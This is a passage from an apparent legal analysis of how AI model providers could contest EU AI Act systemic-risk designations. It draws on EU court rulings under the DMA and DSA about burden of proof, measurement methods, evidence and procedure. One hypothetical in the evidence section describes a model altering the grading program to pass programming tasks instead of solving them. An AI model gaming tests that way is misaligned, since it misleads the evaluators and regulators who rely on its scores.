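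In *Bytedance*, the General Court refused to consider figures that the company had not given the Commission, including a calculation that TikTok had only 5% to 10% of the combined users of nine platforms. It made an exception only for arguments against points in the decision that the company had been unable to comment on earlier. If the same rule applied to AI models, a provider that had forecast a score of 70% and later measured 60% might be unable to use the measurement in court.

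The provider can reasonably argue that the rule should not apply so strictly under the AI Act. The court based the rule on features of the DMA, including the Commission's short deadline for designating gatekeepers and a detailed regulation on how companies must set out their arguments. The AI Act sets the Commission no such deadline. Still, the provider would be safest sending the Commission new results as soon as it has them, and at the latest in response to the draft decision.

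### The burden of proof above and below the threshold

If a model is above the threshold, its provider has to produce evidence that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The guidelines place that burden on the provider in much the same words as recital 23 of the DMA, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reads them the same way. If the model is below the threshold, there is no presumption, so the Commission has to establish that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

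Suppose two models each solve 76% of a set of problems, the leading models solve between 80% and 85%, and the evidence on whether 76% counts as matching them is evenly balanced. The first model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train and the second took 8 × 10^24. The first model stays in the class because its provider has not shown that it falls short, but the Commission should not designate the second because it has not shown that the model more likely than not matches the leaders.

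The contrast would be smaller in court, because the Commission has a margin of discretion in complex assessments. If it designated the second model anyway, the judges might find its conclusion plausible and uphold it. The burden of proof matters more when evidence is missing. If nobody had tested how well the models use software tools, the gap would count against the first model's provider, much as ByteDance lost its argument about ecosystems because it had not described its own services. For the second model, it would count against the Commission, as the missing months at HP did in *Intel*.

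If a provider denies that its model passed the threshold, the Commission should also have to prove that it did, since the presumption applies only once that fact is established. *Bytedance* does not settle this, because the company did not dispute its figures in court. A provider that has notified its model will usually have supplied the figure itself.

A provider might instead try to divide the compute between several versions of a model, but under the guidelines everything it develops from the same large pre-training run counts as one model. Apple lost a comparable argument under the DMA in July 2026, when the General Court held that the versions of its App Store for different devices were a single service, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

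The strict approach to rebuttal will become harder to defend if the threshold stays at 10^25 operations. The DMA's requirements are fixed, but as the leading AI models improve, more models trained with slightly over 10^25 operations will fall well behind them. Successful rebuttals should then become common, and the Commission could hardly insist that each one be exceptional. It can avoid this problem by raising the threshold.

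## Meta, TikTok and Zalando: who sets the measurement method and who bears gaps in the data

ByteDance accepted the user numbers behind its designation, so the General Court did not have to decide how the Commission should count users, or what happens if a company cannot supply a figure. The court dealt with both questions in September 2025, in cases about the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines.

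The DSA imposes extra duties on services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Once the Commission designates such a service as "very large", its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervision. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

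The DSA's term for users is "active recipients", which on a platform includes anyone exposed to information that the platform hosts, even someone who never registers or buys anything. Garot (2026), in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, explains that providers publish their average monthly number every six months, the Commission compares it with the 45 million threshold, and the supervisory fee depends on it. Yet the DSA gives little guidance on how to count. Under Article 33(3) the Commission "may" lay down a method in a delegated act, but by July 2026 it had issued only guidelines. According to the German fashion retailer Zalando, some platforms reported visitors and others logged-in customers.

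### The method in the wrong act

When the European Parliament and the Council pass a law, they can let the Commission supplement or amend its non-essential parts by delegated act. A delegated act is a general rule, and either institution can block it. An implementing act puts a law into effect uniformly, normally under the supervision of a committee of member states, and Parliament cannot veto it. An individual decision applies existing rules to a named company. One measure can be both an implementing act and an individual decision, as the DSA fee decisions were.

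Article 43 of the DSA requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for the fees in a delegated act and then fix each provider's fee in an implementing act. The Commission's delegated regulation of March 2023 contained a formula in which a service's share of the costs depended on its number of users. The Commission could take that number from the provider's published figures, figures it had requested, or any other information it had, but the regulation did not explain how to count users.

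For the 2023 fees, the Commission concluded that it could not reliably compare the providers' own figures, so it used data from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It wrote a common counting method and attached it to every fee decision. Without a common method, services of the same size could pay different fees. As a simplified example, suppose two services split a bill of €9 million in proportion to their users, and each has 100 million visitors, of whom half log in. If one reports visitors and the other reports logged-in users, the first pays €6 million and the second €3 million.

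Meta and TikTok sued separately (T-55/24 and T-58/24). TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the providers' figures or asked for better ones. In its TikTok judgment, the General Court (2025) rejected that argument but agreed with TikTok that the Commission had no power to create a counting method in a fee decision.

The judges agreed that the Commission had good reason to doubt whether the providers' figures were consistent. The Commission could use the analytics firms' data because the delegated regulation did not rank the possible sources and a common method served transparency and equal treatment.

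The fee could not be calculated without a user count. Article 43 required a delegated act to contain the detailed method for the fee, so the General Court held that the act also had to contain at least the main details of how to count users. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting a delegated act, and Parliament and the Council can object afterwards. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by putting the counting method in an annex to its decisions.

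The Commission replied that the annex merely explained its reasoning. The judges disagreed, because the annex's wording, content and length showed it was a general document meant for all providers. The Commission also said that a detailed method in a delegated act might need updating every year as estimating techniques changed. The judges pointed out that the DSA provides for delegated acts on user counts because markets and technology change. They also rejected an argument about business secrets, because the annex contained none.

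The court annulled both companies' fee decisions but kept their effects in place, because it had found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay and immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision. The Commission has up to 12 months after the judgments become final to put the method in a delegated act and set the fees again. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported that the Commission had appealed. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the appeals by early December 2026, so the 12 months have not started and the 2023 fees still stand. MLex's *Meta goes to EU court again* reported that Meta has also challenged its fee for 2025.

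### Zalando's 83 million users

One week before the fee judgments, the General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge to its designation as a very large platform (T-348/23). Zalando sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods on its site through a Partner Programme. The site is an online platform under the DSA only because of these other sellers, since a shop that displays only its own products does not host anyone else's information.

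Zalando had reported about 83.3 million monthly users, according to Courthouse News, but argued that far fewer counted. It used the value of its partners' sales to estimate that around 30 million were exposed to the partners' information, which would have put it well below the threshold.

The General Court rejected the estimate because the legal test was exposure to information, and people see many products they do not buy. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025) explains that when Zalando and a partner sold the same item, customers saw a single product page with the same text and pictures, and learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. As a result, Zalando could not tell which users had seen partners' information, and the Commission could treat all 83 million as exposed to it.

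A rough calculation supports the court. Zalando's estimate implies that partners accounted for about 36% of sales. If they also accounted for 36% of the products people viewed, and each view was an independent draw, 59% of visitors would have seen at least one partner's offer after two products. That is about 49 million people, which is above the threshold. After five products, 89% would have seen one. Real shoppers choose less randomly than this, and some may stick to Zalando's own stock. But Zalando needed to show that more than 38 million people, or 46% of its users, saw no partner information in an average month, and it could not show that with sales figures.

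Zalando also complained that the rules were too vague and that platforms counted users differently. The General Court answered that legal certainty requires clear rules, but not rules that remove every doubt. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that the court left each provider responsible for choosing a reliable method that does not underestimate its users. Zalando could have counted only the people exposed to partners' information if it had been able to identify them reliably. If other platforms counted badly, that suggested they had failed to comply with the DSA, not that the DSA was flawed.

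Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (C-724/25 P). Its six grounds include claims that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex (2026). Peers records that this appeal and Amazon's appeal against a similar defeat were both still pending in October 2026.

That month the General Court also dismissed a challenge by Technius, the provider of the adult site Stripchat, which had relied on legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard. *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), a summary from InfoEUROPA, indicates that Technius still had an interest in a ruling even though the Commission had ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025. This suggests that an AI provider could still get a ruling if newer competitors caused its model to leave the systemic-risk class before the judges decided its case.

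### Whether benchmarks need a delegated act

An AI provider could make the same argument as TikTok. A finding that a model matches the leading models depends on the Commission's choice of tests, settings and margin as much as the DSA fee depended on the user count. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have adopted one. The provider would argue that a finding is unlawful if no delegated act sets out its method, because the Commission has then bypassed Parliament and the Council.

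The wording gives the Commission a good answer to the argument that it must adopt a delegated act first. Article 51(3) calls for a delegated act only "when necessary", so the Commission can use this power as technology changes, whereas Article 43 of the DSA required a delegated act before the Commission could charge any fee. Article 51(1)(a) already requires assessors to use appropriate methods, including benchmarks, and does not make them wait for further legislation. Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate individual models under the criteria in Annex XIII, and separately lets it specify or update those criteria by delegated act. If a delegated act were a precondition, the Commission could not designate any model below the compute threshold on the basis of its capabilities until it had legislated on benchmarks. The legislators would surely have made such a delay explicit.

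*Zalando* also favours the Commission, because the court upheld the designation even though the Commission had never used its power to set a counting method. A&L Goodbody wrote on 9 September 2025 that the judgment arguably took pressure off the Commission to adopt a delegated act setting one. The fee judgments, delivered the next day, renewed that pressure by holding that the user count must have the same meaning throughout the DSA. Garot, building on a point by the legal scholar Martin Husovec, argues that this effectively turns the Commission's power under Article 33(3) into a duty.

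The results are easier to reconcile than that reading suggests. In *Zalando*, the Commission relied on the company's own total and had not written a general counting method. In the *Meta* and *TikTok* fee cases, it had written one but put it in the wrong act. The difference between "may" and "shall" in the two DSA articles also matters. But the wording is less clear for AI, so how the Commission carries out the measurement could be decisive there.

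Suppose the Commission compares the benchmark scores that a provider published when it released its model with the leading models' published scores, and explains in the decision why the gaps are small. The provider can dispute that reasoning, but an argument that the Commission chose the wrong type of legal act should fail. Now suppose the Commission attaches the same 40-page protocol to five designations. The protocol lists 12 tests and treats a model as matching the leaders if it comes within five points of them on at least eight. The protocol looks much more like a general rule, so the provider would have a serious argument that the Commission chose the wrong type of act.

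The Commission would have two further replies in the second case. First, Article 92(6) of the AI Act expressly provides for implementing acts on the detailed arrangements for evaluating models, and the DSA contained no equivalent for user counts. But a rule on which scores put a model in the class is different from arrangements for an evaluation, such as who carries it out and how they get access. Second, the Commission could publish the protocol as guidelines explaining how it intends to use its discretion, as it often does in competition law. But the General Court looked at substance rather than labels in *TikTok*, and it might do so again if the Commission applied a pass mark mechanically.

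The Commission also cannot avoid the problem by inventing a new method for each model. The legal test compares models with one another, so evaluators need to give them the same tests under similar conditions. A provider whose model was tested under harder conditions than its competitors' models could complain of unequal treatment. But applying the same method consistently makes it resemble a general rule more closely.

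A delegated act that set out the main features of the method would largely solve this. It could cover how to choose the leading models, which fields to test and how to deal with leaked questions, and leave the choice of particular benchmarks to individual decisions. The fee judgments required sufficient detail but did not require every step to be included. The drawback is delay. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, either can extend this by another three, and a benchmark can become too easy before that period ends.

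Winning this argument might not free the model from its designation immediately. The second paragraph of Article 264 TFEU lets the EU courts maintain the effects of an act they annul, and the Commission would probably ask them to do so, citing risks to the public. The provider could answer that Meta and TikTok clearly owed a fee and disputed only the amount, while a flawed comparison leaves open whether the model belongs in the class. That answer is persuasive for a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Above that figure, the presumption would apply even without the comparison, so the Commission would have a better case for keeping the designation in force while it corrected the method.

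### When the provider cannot separate its figures

Much the same difficulty as Zalando's could arise under the AI Act's presumption about reach, which applies once 10,000 registered business users have access to a model. Suppose 14,000 businesses have accounts with a provider that offers three models, and the provider estimates from its revenue that only 6,000 of them use the largest. The estimate would fail for the same reason as Zalando's, because it measures use rather than access. To show that fewer than 10,000 had access, the provider would need account records showing which customers could not select that model.

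Training compute is a less exact parallel. Suppose a provider's data centre performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations while training three unrelated models, and the provider kept no record of how many went into each. It attributes 60% of them to the largest model because that model received 60% of the budget, which gives 7.8 × 10^24, below the threshold. The judges would probably consider the budget a poor guide to the number of operations. But the Commission could not assign the total to the largest model, because an operation that trained one model did not train the other two, whereas all of Zalando's visitors could have seen partners' offers. The Commission would have to make its own reasoned estimate, perhaps from the models' sizes and the amount of data in each training run.

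Missing evaluation results raise a similar question. Suppose a model matches the leading models in programming and mathematics, and its provider says the model is much weaker at biology but has never tested this. Under *Zalando*, the provider should not expect the benefit of the doubt on a claim it could have checked. The Commission might reasonably infer broad ability from the results it has, particularly if models with similar scores in programming and mathematics have also done well in biology.

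Several features of *Zalando* limit how far the Commission can take this. The Commission had the company's own user total, and the shared product pages made widespread exposure likely, so it could plausibly infer from this evidence that every user was exposed. A complete lack of biology results, by contrast, would not by itself prove that a model is good at biology. Garot also notes that the General Court saw no problem for designation under the DSA if a platform overestimated its users, while an underestimate would defeat the law's purpose. The AI Act contains no general preference for overestimating a model's capabilities.

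The Commission can also test an AI model itself, although it is not entirely clear that Article 92 lets it demand access solely to classify the model. In *Zalando*, the Commission could not find out for itself what each visitor to the company's site had seen. If the model was publicly available and a biology test would have taken two days, the judges could fairly ask why the Commission relied on an inference instead of running the test. Unlike the missing months at HP in *Intel*, the gap in *Zalando* counted against the company, because only the company could have filled it.

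A provider that has the results and withholds them is in a worse position than one that never ran the test. It cannot easily accuse the Commission of an incomplete investigation after refusing to supply the missing results, and it risks a fine if it had a legal duty to answer. It may also be unable to produce the results for the first time in court. Disclosing only some results is also risky. If a provider submits three low scores and the Commission learns that it ran ten tests, the Commission could reasonably ask for the other seven and give little weight to the three until the provider supplies the rest.

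Zalando's appeal could change how courts treat missing data. According to Retail Insight Network, the company argues that the General Court made platforms prove that they should not have been designated. If the Court of Justice agrees, the Commission will need stronger evidence before it interprets missing data against a provider, at least where no presumption applies. If the Court dismisses the appeal, the Commission can cite the judgment against any AI provider whose records don't support the distinction the provider wants to draw.

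## Evidence a provider can use and how to put it before the Court

Zalando could not show from its records which visitors had seen other sellers' goods, and it was too late to collect that information once the case had begun. An AI provider runs a similar risk with test results, because much of what it can prove in court depends on what it recorded and filed while the Commission was still deciding.

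### Before the decision

The EU courts judge a decision on the facts and law as they stood when the authority adopted it, as the Court of Justice held in *France v Commission* (15/76 and 16/76, 1979). If the Commission designates a model in March and three much stronger models come out in June, the provider cannot use them to have the March decision annulled.

It is less clear whether the provider can rely on a test it ran in June to show how the model compared in March. In *Knauf Gips v Commission* (C-407/08 P, 2010), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that a company may dispute facts in court even if it did not dispute them before the Commission, because no legislation removed that right. But in *Bytedance* the General Court refused to consider figures that the company had not given the Commission. A provider whose model is below the compute threshold has a stronger argument for applying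 *Knauf Gips*, because the AI Act does not require it to rebut anything in advance. The Commission would answer that designating a model does not involve accusing anyone of an infringement, and that it can only assess the information it has. Since the point is unsettled, the provider should give the Commission all useful evidence before the decision.

Under Article 52, as the European Commission reproduces it, a provider notifying a model must submit its arguments with the notification, which is due within two weeks. The provider therefore needs to plan its tests during training. It should file the result for each question as well as the totals, and record the exact model version, instructions, tools and number of attempts. Ideally, it would also run the leading models on the same tests while their current versions are still available.

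Once a study is in the file, the Commission has to consider it. In *Plastics Europe v ECHA* (T-207/18, 2020), a plastics manufacturers' association complained that the chemicals agency had disregarded reliable studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Krajewski's *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* reports that the General Court said it would find a manifest error only if the agency had completely and wrongly disregarded a reliable study that would have made the final decision implausible. The association lost because the agency had given plausible reasons for the weight it gave each study. A provider has a much better chance if the Commission ignored a sound study it had received without giving a reason.

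The provider may also be able to influence the Commission's own tests. Under Article 92(7) of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing before requesting access to the model. The provider could use this dialogue to explain, for example, that some settings make the model's scores unreliable. If the evaluators use those settings anyway, the Commission will need to explain why in its decision.

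### The right to be heard and access to the file

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 contains detailed rules on how a provider can defend itself, but they apply only in proceedings that may lead to a fine. After receiving the Commission's preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they only supply evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but the provider can ask for an extension before the deadline passes.

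The provider gets access to the file only after it receives the preliminary findings, and then sees only the documents they mention, with business secrets removed. The Commission shows the unredacted file only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance, and may require them to read some documents on the Commission's premises. They cannot tell the provider what they learn. The provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may therefore never see a competitor's detailed scores. The outside advisers have one week to ask for a version of a document that the provider may see, so the provider should hire and brief them well before it gets access to the file.

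Even these experts cannot see the internal documents and correspondence of the Commission or the scientific panel. This restriction could conflict with *Technische Universität München*, which gave the university a right to comment on the expert group's information and recommendation. The restriction and the judgment are compatible if the panel's drafts and discussions stay confidential but the Commission discloses any technical findings it relies on. A provider should ask specifically for those findings, because a request for all the panel's papers would almost certainly fail.

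#### What applies to a designation

These rules do not cover a decision that only designates a model or rejects a provider's arguments. *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), a provision of the AI Act, partly fills this gap by extending to model providers a product safety rule, Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Article 18 requires the authority to state the "exact grounds" for a decision and to give the company at least 10 working days to comment beforehand. In urgent cases the authority may decide first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

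The Commission could argue that Article 94 applies only to enforcement, because it is in the enforcement chapter of the Act and designation is in another. But the wording favours the provider, because Article 94 has no such limit and Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order".

Neither provision mentions the file, so to see it the provider must rely on Article 41(2)(b) of the Charter, which gives every person access to their file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy. The Commission cites this right in the preamble to its implementing regulation. In its 2025 guidelines, it also promises to give a provider access to the file before rejecting the provider's arguments. For a designation on the Commission's own initiative, the provider could propose the arrangements that already apply to fines. Those include Commission rules on disclosure to outside experts, so the Commission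 would find it hard to argue that such disclosure is unworkable.

In *Imperial Chemical Industries plc v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), the Court of First Instance annulled a Commission decision as it applied to ICI because the Commission had withheld documents that might have helped ICI's defence. The Commission had accused ICI and its competitor Solvay of sharing the market for soda ash, which is used to make glass, but had not let ICI see the relevant documents from Solvay. The court held that the Commission could not decide alone which documents were useful to the defence, and that disclosure during the court case came too late. Under later case law, including *Aalborg Portland* (C-204/00 P, 2004), a company must show that it could have used the missing document in its defence, but does not have to prove that the document would have changed the result.

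### When the provider has no record of the test

A provider normally relies on its logs to learn how others use its model. But under Article 2(3) of the implementing regulation, the European Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes sense because a provider that saw the evaluation questions could train its next model on them.

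If the provider has no logs, it may not know what the evaluators asked, which instructions and tools they used, or how many attempts they allowed. It could not then repeat the test, and the only record would be the Commission's. Article 2 does not expressly require the Commission to keep a record.

Before disabling its logs, the provider should ask the Commission in writing to preserve the full transcripts, the settings and the evaluation software. It should also keep a copy of the exact model version, and it could propose an encrypted log that an independent third party holds until the evaluation ends. The Commission may disable logging only as far as necessary, so it would need a reason to refuse a log that the provider cannot read.

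*Intel* is a partial precedent. In 2017, the Court of Justice held that the Commission should have made a proper record of an interview with a Dell executive, but Intel's argument failed because it had not shown that the interview contained anything useful to its defence. The duty to record also came from specific rules of competition law, so an AI provider would have to argue that the duty of care requires similar records of evaluations. The provider should also explain what it expected the transcripts to show.

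If the Commission cannot produce transcripts, the provider can also argue that the judges cannot check whether the evidence is accurate and reliable, as *Tetra Laval* requires them to. The argument will be more convincing if the provider has a specific reason to doubt a score, such as a result from an outside laboratory that is 15 points lower.

### Evidence in court

The rules of procedure of the EU General Court (2024) require each side to submit its evidence with its first pleading. The provider may add evidence in its reply if it can justify the delay, and later only in exceptional cases. It can introduce a new ground of challenge only if that ground depends on matters of law or fact that came to light during the case.

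The rules sometimes allow a provider to submit an expert report that was unfinished when it filed its application. In *Baustahlgewebe* (C-185/95 P, 1998), the Court of Justice accepted that evidence answering the other side's evidence is not late. The provider can also explain in its application that a laboratory is repeating the Commission's test, and that the laboratory could not start earlier because the settings first appeared in the decision. If transcripts produced with the Commission's defence reveal a new problem, the provider can raise it in its reply.

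The application itself must set out each argument. The courts treat annexes as evidence and will not search a 200-page technical report for a point that the lawyers did not make. If the evaluators tested the wrong version of the model, for example, the application should say so, explain why that matters, and cite the page of the report that proves it.

The judges can consider a report that a party has paid for. They look at who wrote it, for whom and in what circumstances, and at whether its content seems sound. In *Intel*, a manager's statement counted for more because Dell's own documents supported it. A provider's expert should use data that the Commission can check, and should disclose any tests that went badly for the provider. Krajewski notes that judges at the hearing put questions only to the lawyers, so the report must be clear without its author's explanation.

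#### Confidential material

The General Court normally considers only documents that both sides have seen. A provider that relies on its training records must therefore show them to the Commission, though it can ask the court to keep them from the public and from any competitor that joins the case. It can also request a closed hearing.

The Commission may hold confidential test results from the leading models, which the provider needs to check the comparison. The provider can ask the court to order the Commission to produce them. Under Article 103 of the EU General Court's rules, the judges then examine the results themselves and weigh their confidentiality against the provider's right to a fair hearing. The judges may disclose the results on conditions, for instance to people who promise not to share them, or order a summary of the essential content.

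Stricter rules apply if disclosure would harm the security of the EU or a member state. The Commission might invoke them for transcripts of a model explaining how to make a biological weapon. Under Article 105, the judges may rely on material the provider has not seen if it is essential to the case, but they must take into account that the provider could not comment on it. The provider should ask for a summary that omits the dangerous details but includes the scores, the settings and the evaluators' grading method. With that information, it could dispute most of a finding.

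### Court-appointed experts

The General Court can also commission its own expert report. Its rules allow the judges to define the expert's task and question the expert at a hearing, where the parties' lawyers may also ask questions. Each side has two weeks to object to the expert appointed. The judges may also inspect a "thing", which might include a demonstration of a model.

The best-known use of court experts is in the European Court of Justice's *Wood Pulp* judgment (*A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities*, 1993). In December 1984 the Commission found that more than 40 wood pulp producers and trade associations had infringed the competition rules, mainly by coordinating prices. Its case on announced prices relied largely on producers having announced similar prices at about the same time. The producers said this was how the market normally worked.

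The Court of Justice commissioned two expert reports. For the first, the experts examined whether the Commission's documents showed that prices had moved in parallel. For the second, they analysed the market and concluded that its normal operation explained the similar prices more plausibly than a secret arrangement did. The Court held that parallel behaviour proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. It annulled the main findings on prices and most of the fines.

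A provider could cite *Wood Pulp* to show that judges can get independent help with a technical question, but it should not expect the same result. In that case, the Commission had to prove an infringement, so another plausible explanation was enough to defeat its finding. In a challenge to a designation, the provider would normally have to show that the Commission's own explanation is implausible. The judgment also came more than eight years after the Commission's decision, and an AI model would be obsolete by then.

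Krajewski reports that in practice the EU courts do not appoint experts or hear the parties' experts against each other, although their rules permit both. One reason is that either side could attack the court's expert, and the judges might then need another expert to settle the dispute. Appointing experts could also turn the court into the main decision-maker.

These objections are weaker if the expert is asked a narrow question. An expert asked whether a model "matches" the leaders would be drawn into doing the Commission's job. But whether the answers to 100 test questions appear in a particular training data set is a factual question that an expert could answer in a few days. The provider should ask for an expert in its application, because the EU General Court's rules require a party that asks later to explain the delay.

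### Which evidence proves which defect

Krajewski mainly argues that generalist judges are better at checking whether a technical argument is consistent than whether it is reliable. They can see when two parts of a decision contradict each other, but a consistent account can still be wrong throughout. A specialist's sense of what makes a good study comes largely from experience, which the parties cannot put in a pleading.

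The table therefore ranks five kinds of evidence, starting with those most likely to succeed because judges can check what they prove without choosing between expert opinions.

| Evidence | Defect it can prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | A factual error, such as a wrong score or model version | The Commission may hold the only copy |
| Contamination audit | A relevant factor that the Commission did not consider | The leak must have affected the comparison |
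| Comparison under equal conditions | Inconsistent evidence | The provider needs access to the leading models |
| Independent replication | An unreliable result | Another laboratory may have used the model less skilfully |
| Error margins | Evidence too weak to support the conclusion | The Commission may choose between plausible readings |

A provider's first evidence should be the test transcripts, because judges fully review the facts. Suppose the Commission's software recorded 246 successes on 300 programming tasks, or 82%. If the transcripts show that in 30 of those 246 cases the model altered the grading program instead of solving the task, the correct figure is 216, or 72%, and a judge can understand that correction without knowing how to program.

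An audit for leaked questions is nearly as strong if the Commission never considered the problem, as the titanium dioxide case suggests. It is weaker if the Commission ran its own audit and reached a different conclusion. Krajewski observes that the courts also check whether an authority followed existing specialist guidelines. An audit that uses a published method, preferably one the Commission has endorsed, is therefore harder to dismiss as the provider's own invention.

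A provider can show that the Commission's figures are not comparable by testing the models under equal conditions. If the evaluators gave the provider's model eight hours for each task but took the leading model's score from a two-hour test, the provider can run both models for two hours. If the gap between their scores grows from 3 points to 12, that would be good evidence that the original comparison was misleading.

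Replication is most persuasive when the outside laboratory uses the Commission's own software and settings. If three laboratories do so and obtain scores between 71% and 74% where the Commission reported 84%, the Commission cannot easily attribute the gap to its evaluators' greater skill, as it could if the laboratories had used different software.

Error margins usually rank last among the evidence because they show uncertainty, which alone rarely makes a conclusion implausible. Results for each question can make them more useful. In the earlier example, one model scored 85% and the other 80% on 200 questions, and the margin on the gap was about 7.4 points if the results were independent. But both models answered the same questions. If the leading model alone got 20 questions right and the provider's model alone got another 10 right, the margin falls to about 5.3 points. The provider's model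 could then be at most slightly better than the leader and up to about 10 points worse. The judges would still have to accept that such a gap means the models do not match.

The evaluators' own reservations may help a provider more than any of this evidence. Krajewski describes *Parliament v Commission* (C-144/21, 2023), in which the European Parliament challenged permission to use chromium trioxide, a hazardous chemical. The Court of Justice did not have to settle any scientific dispute. It held that the expert committee had acknowledged too many gaps in the applicant company's data for the Commission to find that the legal conditions had been met. If evaluators wrote that they had too little time to test the model's use of tools, the provider should quote that statement.

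By contrast, three environmental groups lost *TestBioTech v Commission* (T-177/13, 2016) after asking the judges to interpret the science differently from the Commission. They argued that existing studies justified more safety testing of genetically modified soybeans. The General Court acknowledged that some of the Commission's answers were very brief, but found no manifest error.

The drawback of ranking evidence this way is that a grading mistake may be easier to prove than a poorly designed test, even if the poor design distorted the result more. Krajewski doubts that more intensive judicial review can solve this and prefers more transparency and accountability before cases reach a court. This gives providers another reason to raise deeper criticisms with the AI Office, whose technical staff can assess them.

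### While the case is pending

#### Interim measures

A provider can ask the President of the General Court to suspend the designation once it has brought its action. The request must be a separate document containing all the available evidence. The President considers whether the provider has an arguable case, whether it faces a threat of serious and irreparable harm, and whether its interest in suspension outweighs the public interest in applying the designation.

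Two platform cases show how difficult this is. The President refused ByteDance's request because it had not shown a real risk that confidential information would be disclosed, or that disclosure would cause it serious and irreparable harm. In 2023 the President suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a database of advertisements, but in March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed that part of the order (C-639/23 P(R)). Amazon had an arguable case and was likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm, but the Vice-President gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years of delay.

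The Commission would make the same argument about the duties in Article 55. A small provider might succeed if the cost of compliance threatened to bankrupt it before judgment, but the judges would also consider its owners' resources. If the President refuses, the provider can apply again based on new facts.

The case for suspension could be stronger if the Commission took a model off the market, because customers who switched to another model might never return. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission may order this as an urgent interim measure, before it opens fine proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. However, that risk would also count against suspending the order.

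#### How long cases take

The General Court took 18.9 months on average to close a case in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial activities*. The average falls to 16 months if 404 nearly identical pension cases count as one. The Court of Justice took 16.7 months on average across all its cases. A dispute that goes through both courts could therefore easily last almost three years, and a technical one may take longer. More than five years passed between the publication of the titanium dioxide classification and the final judgment.

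An appeal is also likely to fail. In 2025, the Court of Justice dealt with 156 appeals against General Court decisions and set aside the decision in 24, or about 15%.

The provider can request an expedited procedure when it files its case. The Commission then has one month to submit its defence instead of two, and there is normally no second round of written pleadings. The procedure suits a dispute over what the law means or whether the Commission heard the provider. It is less suitable if the provider needs the Commission's transcripts to prove its main point, because the provider might have no written reply in which to use them.

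The Commission normally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but that period stops running while its decision is before the EU courts. The provider therefore cannot avoid a fine by suing and waiting for the period to expire.

#### Reassessment

For a designation under Article 52(4), requesting reassessment may be quicker than going to court. The provider can make a first request six months after the designation and, if the Commission maintains it, a second request six months after that decision. If the Commission answered the first request promptly, the provider could make both during an average court case. The Commission must consider each request but "may decide" whether to reassess the model.

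Under Article 52(5), a reassessment request must give new reasons that "have arisen since the designation decision". The release of several stronger models clearly qualifies. An audit that discovers an old leak of test questions is less certain, because the leak happened before the decision. The provider could say that the reason arose when it discovered the leak, but the Commission could fairly object if the provider could have found it earlier. It is safer for the provider to use such an audit in both the court case and the reassessment request.

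If the Commission replaces the designation with a new decision while the case is pending, the provider can extend its existing case to the new decision under Article 86 of the EU General Court's rules, instead of starting a new one. It must do so within the normal time limit for challenging the new decision, and no later than two weeks after it learns the hearing date.

### After an annulment

The courts treat an annulled decision as if it had never existed, unless they maintain its effects, as they did with the decisions setting fees for Meta and TikTok. The Commission must comply with the judgment, but it does not always have to restart the procedure. In *Spain v Commission* (C-415/96, 1998), the Court of Justice held that an authority may resume a procedure at the point where the error occurred.

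The provider's gain from winning therefore depends on which error it proved. If the Commission failed to hear the provider, it can keep the test results, invite comments and decide again within weeks. If the evaluators ignored a leak of test questions, they must at least examine the leak and may have to repeat the test. If the Commission misunderstood what "match" means, it may have to make a different comparison.

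The provider can also argue that a new designation must compare its model with the leading models at the time of the new decision, because the resulting duties will apply from then on. After 16 months of litigation, that comparison could decide the matter in the provider's favour. The Commission might prefer the original date so that it could still punish earlier breaches of Article 55. Using that date would be hard to justify for a model below the compute threshold if the provider's duties depended entirely on the annulled designation. For a model above the threshold, the duties come from the Act itself, so the provider could still be fined for breaches in the months before the judgment.

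## A worked dispute over a frontier-capability finding

This dispute is invented, including the company, its model, the scores and the dates. No court has ruled on a designation, so the forecasts here are judgments about what the General Court would probably do.

### The designation

A European company with 120 employees and annual turnover of €20 million sells access to a general-purpose model. It trained the model with 6 × 10^24 operations, 60% of the threshold, so the compute presumption does not apply. In February 2027 the scientific panel sends the AI Office a qualified alert about the model. The real panel could be ready to do this by then. Its members started work in June 2026 and were still discussing the scope of their first projects in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

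The AI Office runs five tests of 200 questions each. On 1 June 2027 the Commission designates the model under Article 52(4), after comparing its scores with those of the model that did best overall:

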